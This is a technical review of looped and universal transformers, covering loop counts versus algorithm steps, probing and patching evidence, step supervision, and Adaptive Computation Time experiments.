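# Loop counts in looped and universal transformers compared with the step counts of the algorithms they emulate

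## What is being compared: loops of a network and steps of an algorithm

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind current language models. It turns a sequence of tokens (words, digits or other symbols) into a sequence of vectors and passes those vectors through a stack of layers, each with its own parameters. A looped transformer has a shorter stack and sends the vectors through it many times, using the same parameters on each pass, or loop. Dehghani and colleagues introduced the idea in 2019 as the Universal Transformer, which also learns when to stop looping.

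Algorithms also repeat steps, as when a program that adds up a column of numbers performs the same addition for every row. The loops of such a network might therefore correspond to the steps of some algorithm, with loop 5 doing the work of step 5 and inputs that take the algorithm more steps also taking the network more loops. In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023) compare their network to a processor that runs in cycles, though they warn against relying too heavily on the analogy. They set every weight by hand, so they could decide what each loop does. An ordinary network gets its weights from training, and nobody knows in advance what its loops will do.

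Whether each loop matches one step of a known algorithm matters to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network. Many language models write out their intermediate reasoning as text, called a chain of thought. A looped model can keep this reasoning in its vectors, which people can't read without decoding tools. If loops and steps matched, a researcher could halt the network after any loop, decode its state, and compare it with the algorithm's value at that step to find the loop where a wrong answer began. Without the match, the researcher has to work out what each loop does, possibly afresh for every input. In *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe this match as the implicit assumption behind training recipes, stopping rules and interpretability work, and then ask whether it is true.

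### One block, many passes

A transformer layer has two parts. In the attention part, every position in the sequence gathers information from other positions: the layer scores how relevant each one is, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted average to the position's own vector. In the feed-forward part, a small network transforms each position's vector separately, with no exchange between positions, and adds the result. In the notation of Giannou and colleagues, with one column of X per token:

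Attn(X) = X + Σᵢ VᵢX · softmax(XᵀKᵢᵀQᵢX)

f(X) = Attn(X) + W₂ · ReLU(W₁ · Attn(X) + b₁) + b₂

The sum runs over several parallel attention heads. K, Q, V and W are learned weight matrices, b₁ and b₂ are learned offsets, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Both lines copy the existing state and add to it, so old content stays until some layer adds something that cancels it.

A block is one or more such layers. F denotes the block, and h_t denotes the vectors of the whole sequence after t loops. The simplest looped transformer computes h_{t+1} = F(h_t), starting from the embedded input h_0. The input enters only once, so the state has to carry whatever later loops need from it. Many designs use input injection, which adds the embedded input e again at every loop, giving h_{t+1} = F(h_t, e). Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse in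 Looped Transformers*, use a version that starts from an all-zero state and computes F(h_t + e). The models of Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, have no injection but add a learned vector for the loop number, so the block can behave somewhat differently at loop 3 and loop 7 even though its weights are the same.

When a looped model injects its input, a concept readable in the state at loop 10 was not necessarily carried over from loop 9. In Huginn, a language model that injects its input, a concept that appears by the second or third loop stays readable through all sixteen. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), an analysis of how looped language models carry information, attributes this to the injected input rather than to the recurrent state.

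A loop also differs from a layer, because one loop can apply several layers. Sesodia and colleagues write L × T for a block of L layers looped T times, and call the product the effective depth. Their 4 × 8 model applies 32 layers in sequence but stores 3.2 million parameters, compared with 25.7 million for an untied model with 32 different layers. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) counts each layer in each loop as one step of effective depth. With a four-layer block, this gives four times as many steps as counting loops, so a single loop can contain several dependent operations. Whether a network takes "one step per loop" depends on the size of its block as well as on the task.

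### Seven steps or three

An algorithm's steps are also hard to count. The relevant count is the number of dependent operations, those that must wait for an earlier result, and one task can have several such counts.

The running products of eight items are the first item, the product of the first two, and so on up to the product of all eight. The operation can be multiplication, addition, the composition of permutations, or anything else associative, meaning that the grouping of the items doesn't affect the result. Working from left to right takes seven operations, or n − 1 for n items, and each operation after the first needs the result of the previous one.

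A parallel scan gets there in three rounds. In the version that San Diego State University's *CS 662 Theory of Parallel Algorithms* (1996) sets out, every position combines its value with the one a certain distance to its left, all at the same time, and the distance doubles from round to round. Here it is with addition, on the numbers 1 to 8:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
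| Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| After round 1 (distance 1) | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 |
| After round 2 (distance 2) | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 18 | 22 | 26 |
| After round 3 (distance 4) | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 15 | 21 | 28 | 36 |

Each position covers two items after one round, four after two and eight after three. For 64 items, the left-to-right method takes 63 sequential operations and the scan takes 6 rounds. The scan does more work in total (17 additions against 7 for eight items), but no addition depends on another in the same round. The number of rounds also depends on the type of parallel scan. MIT's *Parallel Prefix* (2004) describes a variant that sums pairs up a tree and then fills in the results on the way down. This variant does less total work but takes about 2 log2 n rounds, or 12 for 64 items.

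The intermediate values also differ. After round 2, position 8 holds 26 (5 + 6 + 7 + 8), which the left-to-right method never produces.

The number of steps in an eight-hop walk also depends on the method. Suppose every node in a graph points to exactly one successor, and the task is to name the node eight hops from a start node s. Following the pointers one by one takes eight lookups. Alternatively, in each round, every node can replace its pointer with its successor's pointer. The pointers then span two hops after one round, four after two, and eight after three, at which point the entry for s holds the answer. A 64-hop walk takes 64 lookups or 6 rounds of doubling. In the eight-hop case, doubling puts only the nodes at hops 1, 2, 4 and 8 in the entry for s. The graph's structure can also provide another route. Sesodia and colleagues point out that on a ring of 16 nodes, 12 hops forward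 lead to the same node as 4 hops backward.

Attention suits the doubling methods because every position can read from other positions in parallel, and transformers do learn these methods in training. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) studies the task of finding the last earlier occurrence of a token, moving to the token that followed it, and repeating this k times. The paper proves that ⌊log2 k⌋ + 2 layers suffice, although following the hops one at a time takes k steps. The ordinary, unlooped models trained in the paper matched this threshold, with five layers handling up to 8 hops and six layers up to 16.

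*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general result about automata, which are machines with a finite number of states that read symbols one at a time and change state after each. A transformer can reproduce T of these changes with depth proportional to log T, by combining the rules for changing state instead of carrying one state forward. For some automata, the depth does not need to grow with T. For example, tracking whether a count is odd or even takes a single layer, in which attention does the counting and the feed-forward part finds the remainder after division by two. The paper calls any solution whose depth grows more slowly than T a shortcut. It also reports that the learned shortcuts performed poorly on sequence lengths outside the training range.

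A loop count of 6 on a 64-item input does not show that a network has skipped the algorithm, because the network may be running a different one.

### Growth, match and use

Someone who says that a looped transformer runs an algorithm may be making any of three claims, given here from weakest to strongest. The growth claim is that, as inputs get longer, the number of loops grows at the same rate as the number of steps in the algorithm. The match claim is that after loop t the network's state holds what the algorithm holds after step t. The use claim is that the network uses that content to reach its answer. Evidence for a weaker claim is not enough to establish a stronger one.

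To test how the loop count grows with input length, the experimenter runs one trained model on inputs of different lengths, allowing more loops than it should need. For the inputs the model gets right, the experimenter plots the loop at which the answer settles against input length. A flat curve suggests a shortcut, a logarithmic curve suggests a parallel scan, and a straight line suggests serial work. Zhang and colleagues define a measure of this settling point, convergence time, and their results on running products depend on it. The curve does not show what the model's state contains, and a straight line would also result if information merely spread a fixed distance through the sequence per loop.

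Testing whether a network's loops match an algorithm's steps requires a task whose intermediate values are all known, a specific algorithm that predicts them, and a reading of the network's state after every loop. It also requires examining inputs individually, because averages can hide different computations on different inputs. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) reports on a model trained to walk eight hops in eight loops. With the same weights, the model advanced mainly one node per loop on one walk and mainly two on another.

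Reading a value from the network's state is not enough to support the use claim, since a network can hold a value that plays no part in its answer. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Shalev Merin, 2026) gives an example from Qwen2.5-7B, a standard, unlooped language model. The model had to name the capital of the country in which a given city lies, without writing the country. A classifier could read the country from the state at the last token of the prompt with an accuracy of 0.92 to 1.00, but replacing the entire state at that token did not change the answer. The model had used the country at an earlier position, and the information the classifier read at the last token was left over.

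### Probes, the logit lens and patching

Researchers usually read a state with a linear probe, a simple classifier fitted to a network's hidden vectors to predict a chosen quantity. Sesodia and colleagues fitted one for every layer and every hop of their walks, using 4,000 prompts, and tested it on 1,000 others. They then subtracted the accuracy of a second probe fitted to shuffled labels, which shows how well a probe does when the labels are unrelated to the vectors.

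A probe can miss a value that is present in the network's state, or seem to find one that the network never computed. Shalev Merin took arithmetic word problems and made ten copies of each that differed in one digit, so any difference in the state at the last token had to come from that digit. In Ouro-1.4B, a looped language model, comparing the copies with each other recovered the digit with an accuracy of 0.92 to 0.97. A standard probe, which sees one prompt at a time, reached 0.15 to 0.23, where guessing gives 0.10, so a failed probe is weak evidence that a value is absent. A successful probe is also weak evidence of computation, because even a colour word in an irrelevant sentence left a trace at the last token. A probe that seems to find a + b may be picking up a and b.

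How much this matters depends on the task. On additions with no story around them, a standard probe scored 0.96 or better for both numbers, so missed values should matter less in the small synthetic tasks that supply most of the evidence on loops. Probes could still be reading the inputs, however. As a partial check, Sesodia and colleagues ran their probes on an untrained looped model and got results within 0.008 of chance, so the signal in the trained models came from training.

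The logit lens needs no fitting. It applies the network's own output layer to the state after loop t, giving the answer the network would have produced had it stopped there. It detects only information that is already in the format of an answer. For the permutation walks, Sesodia and colleagues trained each model several times from different random starting points. The lens followed every hop in just one of those runs per loop budget, while probes on four-hop walks recovered every hop in most runs. The lens is more reliable for Ouro, whose training made the state at the end of each loop decodable. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* reports that the lens's top choice there agrees with the final one for 60 to 92% of tokens.

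Activation patching directly tests whether a network uses an intermediate state. The experimenter copies part of the hidden state from a run on one input into a run on another, lets the remaining loops finish, and checks which input's answer the network produces. Zhou and colleagues provide a particularly clean case. Their models simulate a small machine that changes state and emits a symbol for each of 32 inputs, with one loop per input. They took two input sequences for the same machine that differed only within the first eight symbols, moved the vector at position 8 from one run into the other after loop 8, and used an exact simulator to compute the correct continuation. In all 237 pairs where the swap should make a difference, and in each of ten models, every state and output over the next 24 steps followed the transplanted vector.

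That is about as strong as evidence for the use claim gets, but the paper acknowledges that the experiment shows only that the vector suffices to drive the rest of the computation, not that it is a unique code for the machine's state. A whole vector also carries other information. Replacing only the part linked to one value is more specific, but that part can overlap with the part linked to another. In one of the tasks that Shalev Merin examined, a patch aimed at an intermediate result changed the answer in 28 to 35% of pairs, but in only 1 to 3% once the patch no longer included a digit copied from the question. Timing also matters. A patch just before the output will almost always change the answer, because the state already contains the answer by then.

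### Loops given, needed and spent

"The number of loops" is also ambiguous. It can mean the loop budget the designer sets, the number of loops the model needs before its answer stops changing, or, if the model has a halting rule, the number it runs before the rule stops it.

These counts differ in Ouro, which has a budget of four loops. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* reports that the output after loop 3 already matches the final output for 92% of tokens. Ouro's trained exit gate gives the four loops exit probabilities of 0.03, 0.14, 0.34 and 0.49, for an average of 3.3 loops. Nearly half the probability is on the fourth loop, which changes the output for only about 8% of tokens.

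Only the number of loops a network needs is relevant to the growth claim. When an experimenter grants one loop per input symbol, the loop budget grows with the input by design, so we learn nothing about the network by plotting it. The number needed depends on training as well as the task. Zhang and colleagues found that the loop budget in training determines the frontier speed, the number of further positions that a model solves per loop.

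Running more loops than needed can make a model lose a correct answer, an effect researchers call overthinking. *Right Direction, Wrong Step* (2026) credits Kaya and colleagues with identifying it in 2019, in networks whose deeper layers turned correct predictions into errors. Bansal and colleagues applied the term to recurrent networks in 2022. Zhou and colleagues trained models to give the last answer at loop 32. On the same inputs, accuracy was 100% at loop 32, 61% at loop 33 and 22% at loop 64.

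A decline like this does not show that the network failed to run the algorithm. A textbook procedure stops when it is done, but a loop that takes one hop per pass and keeps no count would reach the ninth node after loop 9, even if it had completed an eight-hop walk correctly one loop earlier. Whether an answer survives the extra loops depends heavily on the training objective. When Zhou and colleagues scored one randomly chosen position per example instead of always the last, early answers had to remain readable until the final loop, and 99.8% of the last answers survived to loop 64. Architecture can also help. In *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*, Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026) saw later loops overwrite correct intermediate deductions, and built a model that keeps a running summary of its earlier states. On hard Sudoku puzzles,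 this model kept improving beyond 20,000 effective steps.

A halting rule that freezes each position as soon as its answer is readable can also fail. In the machine-simulation task, the answer at position k first becomes readable at loop k. When Zhou and colleagues froze each position at that loop, in models that retain their answers well, accuracy on the last position fell from 100% to between 4 and 6%. Freezing each position four loops later did not reduce accuracy. Later positions depended on information that was not yet in the earlier positions' vectors when their answers first became readable.

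## Loops designed or supervised to follow an algorithm

A researcher can build in one algorithm step per loop by setting the network's weights by hand or by training the network with a target for every loop instead of only for the final answer. Both methods require choosing the algorithm in advance, so the loops can be compared with its known steps. Feeding in one input item per loop also imposes an order, as in some of the experiments on running products.

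### One instruction per loop

Giannou and colleagues set the weights of a looped transformer so that it runs programs. The columns of its input sequence form three groups. One holds the program, with one instruction per column, and another holds the memory, with one binary number per column. The rest are a scratchpad, where the network copies whatever it is working on and keeps a program counter, the address of the next instruction.

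Every instruction has the form SUBLEQ(a, b, c), short for "subtract and branch if less than or equal to zero". It subtracts the number at address a from the number at address b and stores the result at b. If the result is zero or less, the program jumps to instruction c. Otherwise, it continues with the next instruction. With unlimited memory, this one type of instruction can express any computer program.

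In one loop, the network uses nine layers to copy the current instruction to the scratchpad, copy the two numbers, subtract them, write the result back to memory and update the program counter. It copies using attention, which scores each pair of columns by the dot product of their addresses, stored as strings of +1s and −1s. The score is highest when the addresses are identical, so the scratchpad can fetch the column whose address it holds. Softmax never gives the other columns a weight of exactly zero, so each copy has a small error. One layer per loop rounds the entries back to exact values before these errors can build up.

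The following program subtracts A from B until B is no longer positive. Address Z always holds zero.

1. SUBLEQ(A, B, 3)
2. SUBLEQ(Z, Z, 1)
3. End

Instruction 2 subtracts zero from zero, so it always jumps back to instruction 1. With A = 3 and B = 5, the loops go like this:

| Loop | Instruction | Subtraction | Zero or less? | Next instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | B = 5 − 3 = 2 | No | 2 |
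| 2 | 2 | Z = 0 − 0 = 0 | Yes | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | B = 2 − 3 = −1 | Yes | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | −1 − 0 = −1 | Yes | 3 |

The end instruction subtracts zero from a stored −1 and jumps to itself, so additional loops leave the memory unchanged and cannot cause overthinking.

If B starts at 50, the same weights need 33 loops to reach the end instruction, 17 for subtractions and 16 for jumps. The growth, match and use claims all hold by construction, because each loop executes one instruction, the memory after loop t matches the program's memory after t instructions, and the next loop gets its numbers from that memory. But the steps are those of a very low-level language. Most people would count two steps in subtracting 3 from 5 until nothing positive is left, while the network needs three loops because the jump is a separate instruction.

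The designer can make each loop do more work. In a second version, Giannou and colleagues replaced the subtraction with a choice from a fixed set of functions, such as matrix multiplication, and proved that T loops run T of these instructions. Thirteen layers are enough for a looped transformer to invert matrices or to train a small neural network by gradient descent.

### Textbook graph algorithms

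Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2024), in *Simulation of Graph Algorithms with Looped Transformers*, set a looped transformer's weights by hand to run several textbook graph algorithms. One is Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest routes from a starting node. It repeatedly picks the nearest unvisited node and checks whether going through it shortens the route to any of its neighbours.

Their definition of simulation is strict. Let h_F be one step of the algorithm and h_T the network that should carry it out, with g_e translating the algorithm's values into the network's vectors and g_d translating them back. The network simulates the step if, for every input x,

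h_F(x) = g_d(h_T(g_e(x)))

and it simulates the algorithm if this holds for every step. A network that reaches the right answer through a wrong intermediate value fails.

The network reads the graph through extra attention heads, which multiply their result by the graph's adjacency matrix, a table of the connections between nodes. Because the graph stays outside the network's state, the number of weights doesn't depend on the number of nodes. Dijkstra's algorithm takes 17 layers, as does breadth-first search, which explores a graph outwards from one node, nearest nodes first. The largest single-algorithm network has 22 layers and finds groups of nodes that can all reach one another.

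Ordinary programs have loops inside loops, but a looped transformer has only one loop, so Back de Luca and Fountoulakis had to rewrite the algorithms to fit. Their versions keep flags in the state that control which part of the program can make changes. Finding the nearest unvisited node takes a number of loops proportional to n, the number of nodes, and the rest of the program waits until that is done. Visiting all n nodes therefore takes on the order of n² loops. Dijkstra's algorithm normally checks neighbours one at a time, but the network checks them all at once. The loops match the rewritten algorithm exactly but the textbook version only loosely, because one textbook step can take many loops and several textbook steps can share one.

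The hand-set weights gave correct results on all 32 of the 64-node test graphs for each of four algorithms. Numerical precision limits the graph size, however. The network represents node addresses as points on a circle, which has room for about 628 nodes at the spacing used in these tests. On a graph that exceeds the limits, the network might give a wrong answer or never stop. The tested version blocks all writing once the algorithm has finished, so extra loops do not change the answer.

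### Fewer loops than steps

Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) prove in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* that T loops can simulate T steps of chain of thought. A loop normally updates every position in the sequence. If the network masks the updates so that each loop fills in only one new position, it imitates a model that writes one token per step.

Updating one position at a time wastes most of what a loop can do. To work out how much a looped model could save, Xu and Sato (2025), in *To CoT or To Loop?*, describe a calculation as a graph in which each operation is a node, with arrows coming in from the values it needs. The size of the graph is its number of nodes, and its depth is the number of operations in the longest chain in which each one needs the result of the one before. Take this calculation:

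(3 + 4) × (6 − 1) + (8 ÷ 2) × (5 + 2)

The calculation has seven operations. (Its formal size also counts the eight inputs, which are already in the prompt.) A chain of thought takes seven steps, writing down the results one by one: 7, 5, 4, 7, 35, 28, 63. A looped model can do it in three loops, computing 7, 5, 4 and 7 in the first, 35 and 28 in the second, and 63 in the third. If each operation needed the result of the one before, the depth would also be seven, and looping would not reduce the number of steps unless there was a shallower way to do the same calculation.

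Xu and Sato prove that a number of loops proportional to the graph's depth is enough, while chain of thought can perform the same computation with a number of steps proportional to the graph's size. But the later version of the work, *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026), lets the looped network's parameter count grow with the size of the graph and allows a different network for each input length. The growth claim requires more than this result because it concerns one trained network on inputs of many lengths.

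For some tasks, the number of loops only has to grow with the logarithm of the input size. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves this for graph connectivity, which means deciding whether a path leads from one node to another. The same doubling that shortens a walk along pointers suggests why so few loops could be enough. Each round doubles the path length covered, so ten rounds cover every path in a graph of 1,000 nodes. Breadth-first search could need 999 rounds on the same graph if the nodes form a single line.

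Chain of thought can't match this with log n steps, assuming that certain classes of problems are different, as most complexity theorists believe. Xu and Sato explain that in log n steps, a model can write only polynomially many different texts in n, and a circuit of fixed depth can go through all of them in parallel. Such a short chain of thought therefore adds no power beyond that of fixed depth, whereas log n loops make the computation deeper.

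Xu and Sato also trained both kinds of model. Their accuracies, in percent, were:

| Loops or written steps | Composing 64 group elements | Graph connectivity | Arithmetic expressions | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 loops | 0.8 | 80.8 | 43.7 | 57.3 |
| 4 loops | 0.8 | 95.8 | 99.4 | 72.9 |
| 6 loops | 100.0 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 86.2 |
| 8 loops | 100.0 | 99.0 | 99.7 | 90.7 |
| 8 steps | 0.8 | 81.0 | 47.3 | 76.5 |
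| 16 steps | 0.8 | 81.4 | 47.6 | 80.9 |
| 32 steps | 100.0 | 88.2 | 48.2 | 87.5 |
| 64 steps | 100.0 | 100.0 | 82.5 | 94.8 |

Six loops, the number of rounds a parallel scan would take, were enough to compose 64 elements. For edit distance, the smallest number of changes that turns one string into another, eight loops were slightly less accurate than 64 written steps. In tests on connectivity and arithmetic, the number of loops needed for high accuracy grew only logarithmically with input size. This supports a growth claim for a parallel algorithm, but it is little evidence for the match claim because the tests measured only accuracy. The models were also trained differently. The chain-of-thought models learned from the written steps of sequential algorithms, while some of the looped models learned from a curriculum.

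Chain of thought can choose its tokens at random, so it can run randomized algorithms, such as ones that estimate how many solutions a logical formula has. A looped model's hidden computation is deterministic. Under another standard assumption, Xu and Sato prove that for some counting problems, no reasonable number of loops can make up for the lack of randomness.

A model can also write tokens and loop between them. Zhou and Lu (2026), in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, construct a network that runs its block L times for every token it writes, and each loop simulates one step of a machine. If L is 4, the text shows only every fourth state of the machine. This reduces both the number of tokens and the length of text the model must look back over by a factor of L.

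At loop 3 of a new token, for example, the network can read only what it stored at loop 3 of earlier tokens. Zhou and Lu solve this problem by choosing the sizes of the machine's queues so that each value is available at the loop where it is used. They also assume that the network's storage is filled correctly before it starts, and they don't count the work this takes. In such a model, the step count is the number of loops per token multiplied by the length of the text.

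### Hints for every step

Training can also aim directly for a match between loops and algorithm steps. The CLRS benchmark, named after a standard algorithms textbook, covers 30 algorithms and provides their intermediate states as "hints". In bubble sort, which compares pairs of items and swaps those in the wrong order, a hint gives the current order of the items and the two to compare next. The network applies the same module at every step and predicts the hint each time. Training penalizes wrong predictions, and the network can use its prediction as input to the next step.

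Most of the evidence from CLRS comes from graph neural networks, which pass messages between the nodes of a graph, rather than from transformers. But like looped transformers, these networks reuse the same weights at every step, so the effect of supervising the steps is relevant here.

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, compared training with and without hints, using inputs of up to 16 items for training and 64 for testing. On heapsort, a network trained with hints in the standard way scored 32.1%, and one trained without them scored 68.5%. Their improved method of training without hints beat standard training with hints on 14 of 18 tasks. For sorting, they then added a training term that encouraged the network to treat two lists alike if their items have the same relative order, and the score reached 98.7%.

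Hints work much better with a different training method. In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Causal Regularisation*, Bevilacqua, Nikiforou and colleagues (2023) trained the network to predict the same next step on different inputs when the algorithm would do the same thing next, as it often does. For instance, when bubble sort compares two items, the other items don't affect the next step. This training raised the heapsort score to 95.2%. On all-pairs shortest paths, it scored 72.2%, compared with 42.2% for Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's network without hints. Sorting therefore seems to need no step supervision, but some longer graph algorithms benefit a lot from it.

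The networks without hints worked differently from the algorithms. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained networks on insertion sort, which puts items into place one after another, and compared the predictions after each step with the final output. With hints, the predictions changed partly in sequence, as in the algorithm. Without hints, the predictions matched almost all of the final output after the first few steps, which suggests that the network had found a more parallel method.

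Giving the network more steps didn't change its accuracy much either. It scored 90.7% with as many steps as insertion sort takes and 91.0% with the far larger number that bubble sort takes, so a network can run for as many steps as bubble sort without executing that algorithm.

Hints don't guarantee that the network uses the states it learns to predict. In the insertion sort experiment, the network trained with hints had trouble relating its intermediate predictions to its final output. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova suggest that it may treat the hints as a separate task. If so, the match claim could be true of such a network even if the use claim is false.

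### One hop per loop in a language model

Shapiro (2026), in *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model*, applied this kind of supervision to a transformer. Shapiro started with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model with 24 layers, and turned the middle 12 into a block that can loop, leaving 6 on either side. An added connection feeds the output of the first 6 layers back into the block on every loop after the first.

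The task is to follow a list of rules for a given number of steps. Suppose the rules include A → C, C → F and F → B, and the model must find where three steps from A lead. Training requires the model's output layer to produce C from the state after loop 1, F after loop 2 and B after loop 3. In a final phase of 1,000 training steps, Shapiro graded only the last answer, to see if the model would keep working step by step without being rewarded for it.

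On new problems of one to four steps, 625 of 640 states still held the correct intermediate value. Shapiro also ran the model for more loops than the problems required. The extra loops continued correctly along the chain of rules in 357 of 384 cases, and the model stayed on its answer in only one. This continuation is also evidence for the use claim, because the weights and the injected input are the same in every later loop, so only the carried state can indicate how far along the chain the model is.

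Shapiro got similar results by leaving the original weights unchanged and training 6 million added parameters, compared with about 181 million trained in the main version. After the answers-only phase, 636 of 640 states were correct.

The procedure also worked for up to about one and a half times as many steps as in training. Shapiro measured how many steps the model could take before its accuracy fell below about 71%. The limit was 11.6 steps after training on up to 8 steps, and 17.9 after training on up to 12.

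For comparison, Shapiro trained the original model to write out its steps as text. Both models trained on problems of up to 8 steps. The writing model was nearly perfect up to 10 steps but solved only 13 of 128 problems at 11 steps and none at 12 to 14. Across 11 to 14 steps, the looped model scored 53.1% and the writing model 2.5%. However, the two had different training histories, and the looped model was given the correct number of loops. When Shapiro trained a component to choose that number, it was right on 9.1% of problems, barely better than the 8.3% it would get by always choosing the same one of the 12 possible loop counts. The looped model solved 98.8% of the same problems when given the correct number.

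The model's performance also depended on how the task was presented. When Shapiro reworded the rules as people handing a token to one another, accuracy was 17.4%, and it rose to 86.0% only after further training on such sentences. The model could learn to apply the rules in reverse when trained on that alone, but Shapiro found no way to add this skill without damaging the first one or the model's other abilities.

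### Whether training finds such weights

The hand-built networks prove that a single block can run an algorithm step by step. Shapiro's model shows that ordinary training can produce such a block if every step has a target. Most networks get no such targets, and it's much less clear that training on answers alone would produce one too.

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis explain why training would struggle to find weights like theirs. Their algorithms depend on sharp decisions, such as whether one distance c is less than another distance d. Their network approximates this decision with a steep ramp:

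[c < d] ≈ (ReLU(d − c) − ReLU(d − c − ε)) / ε

The output rises from 0 to 1 as d − c goes from 0 to ε. A small ε makes the comparison accurate, but tiny changes to the weights can then ruin the result. The weights that work lie in a narrow, steep-sided region of the training loss, which is hard for gradient descent to find. In the experiments, this problem got worse as ε got smaller.

Zhou and Lu conjecture another difficulty for models that loop between tokens, though they did not train a model to test it. Ordinary language model training rewards only the correct next token, so it gives no direct feedback on the steps hidden in between, and more loops per token hide more of the computation.

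Shapiro's model had already learned the procedure before the phase with answers only, so that phase doesn't settle the question. None of the five systems in Shapiro's main comparison was a looped model trained on answers alone from the start. The sorting networks trained without hints are a closer test, and they moved away from the sequential algorithm.

They may still have run an algorithm. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis suspect that trained networks that work well on new inputs may have learned methods that avoid if-then decisions. Comparing the states of such a network with those of the textbook algorithm would show a mismatch, even if the network was following a working algorithm of its own.

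## Learned stopping in Universal Transformers and PonderNet

Shapiro's looped model followed chains of rules well when given the right number of loops, but the component that chose this number was barely better than guessing. Researchers have been training networks to set their own number of loops since 2016. A learned loop count that rises with an algorithm's step count is better evidence for the growth claim than one the experimenter matched to the input. But training also has to push the network to stop, which affects the count as well.

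### Adaptive Computation Time

*Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) studies recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a state from each item to the next. These networks normally update their state once per item. Adaptive Computation Time (ACT) lets them repeat the update on the same item with the same weights, so each update counts as one loop.

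After each loop, a small added unit computes a halting value between 0 and 1 from the state. The network adds up these values and stops when the sum reaches 1 − ε. Graves set ε to 0.01, so that a first halting value of 0.99 is enough to stop after one loop. ACT also uses the halting values as weights to average the states. The last value usually takes the sum past 1, so ACT replaces it with the remainder, 1 minus the sum of the earlier values.

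Suppose the halting values for one token are 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and the state is a single number:

| Loop | Halting value | Running sum | Weight | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 6 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.2 (remainder) | 7 |

The network stops after loop 4 and passes on the weighted average of the four states:

0.1 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.4 × 6 + 0.2 × 7 = 5.2

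This makes it harder to claim a match, because 5.2 is not the state after any loop. Graves notes that the weight tends to concentrate on a single loop as training converges, which would remove the problem.

More loops usually mean fewer errors, so without a penalty the network would run for as long as it could. ACT therefore charges for time. If N is the number of loops and R the remainder, the ponder cost of a token is N + R, or 4.2 in the example. Training minimizes

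task error + τ × (sum of N + R over all tokens)

where τ, the time penalty, sets the price of a loop. With τ = 0.001, this token adds 0.0042.

Gradient descent can directly reduce only R, because N is a whole number. Raising the second halting value from 0.3 to 0.4 lowers the remainder to 0.1 and the ponder cost to 4.1. Raising it to 0.5 brings the running sum to 1.0 at loop 3, so the network stops one loop earlier and the cost drops to 3.4. The training procedure treats N as fixed, so the gradient doesn't account for such jumps.

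Graves also tried treating the halting values as probabilities of stopping and penalizing the expected number of loops. The networks learned to keep the expected number low while still running for many loops. Their first halting value was almost high enough to stop, the next ones were zero, and a high value ended the run only much later. The last state had a tiny weight in the average, but the networks learned to make its numbers so large that it dominated anyway.

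### Ponder time on four tasks

Ponder time is the number of loops a network uses on an input. Graves measured it on four tasks with adjustable difficulty, training 20 networks for each value of τ.

| Task | Difficulty | Steps in a natural algorithm | Ponder time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity: is the number of 1s odd or even? | 1 to 64 bits | One per bit, or up to 6 parallel rounds | Roughly linear in the number of bits at intermediate τ |
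| Logic: apply a chain of gates such as AND | 1 to 10 gates per item | One per gate | High for one gate, rising from 5 to 10 gates |
| Addition: keep a running total | 1 to 5 digits per number | One per digit | Roughly linear in the number of digits |
| Sorting | 2 to 15 numbers | About log2 n per number | Rises more slowly than n |

Addition comes closest to one loop per step. In the networks with the highest time penalties, each additional digit took about one more loop, as Graves expected of an efficient method. At other penalties, the number of extra loops per digit was not always close to one, yet the networks solved the task perfectly at every penalty he tried. A high penalty may remove wasted loops until only the necessary ones are left, but the number of loops per digit still depends on the penalty used in training.

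On the logic task, the average loop count is misleadingly close to one per gate. The networks with the lowest penalties clustered around 5 to 6 loops, and the average item had 5.5 gates, but some networks took more than 10 loops to evaluate a single gate. Graves suggests that the networks learned to treat up to about five gates as one combined operation and needed a step-by-step method only for longer chains.

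On parity, networks without ACT got nearly 40% of inputs wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. With ACT and a time penalty τ of 0.03 or lower, the average error was below 5%. Ponder time rose faster with the number of bits when τ was lower, and in some of the networks with the lowest penalties it rose sharply after about 32 bits. Graves speculates that a higher penalty leads the network to process larger chunks of the input in each loop and then combine the results. If so, each loop could still be a step of an algorithm, but the algorithm would depend on τ.

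In the sorting task, the network received the numbers one at a time. An efficient method needs on the order of n log n comparisons to sort n numbers, or log n per number. The ponder time per number grew more slowly than n, but Graves could not tell whether the growth was logarithmic. Most of the loops came in a burst near the end of the list. The best networks did about nine times as much computation as those without ACT and still got about 6% of the lists wrong.

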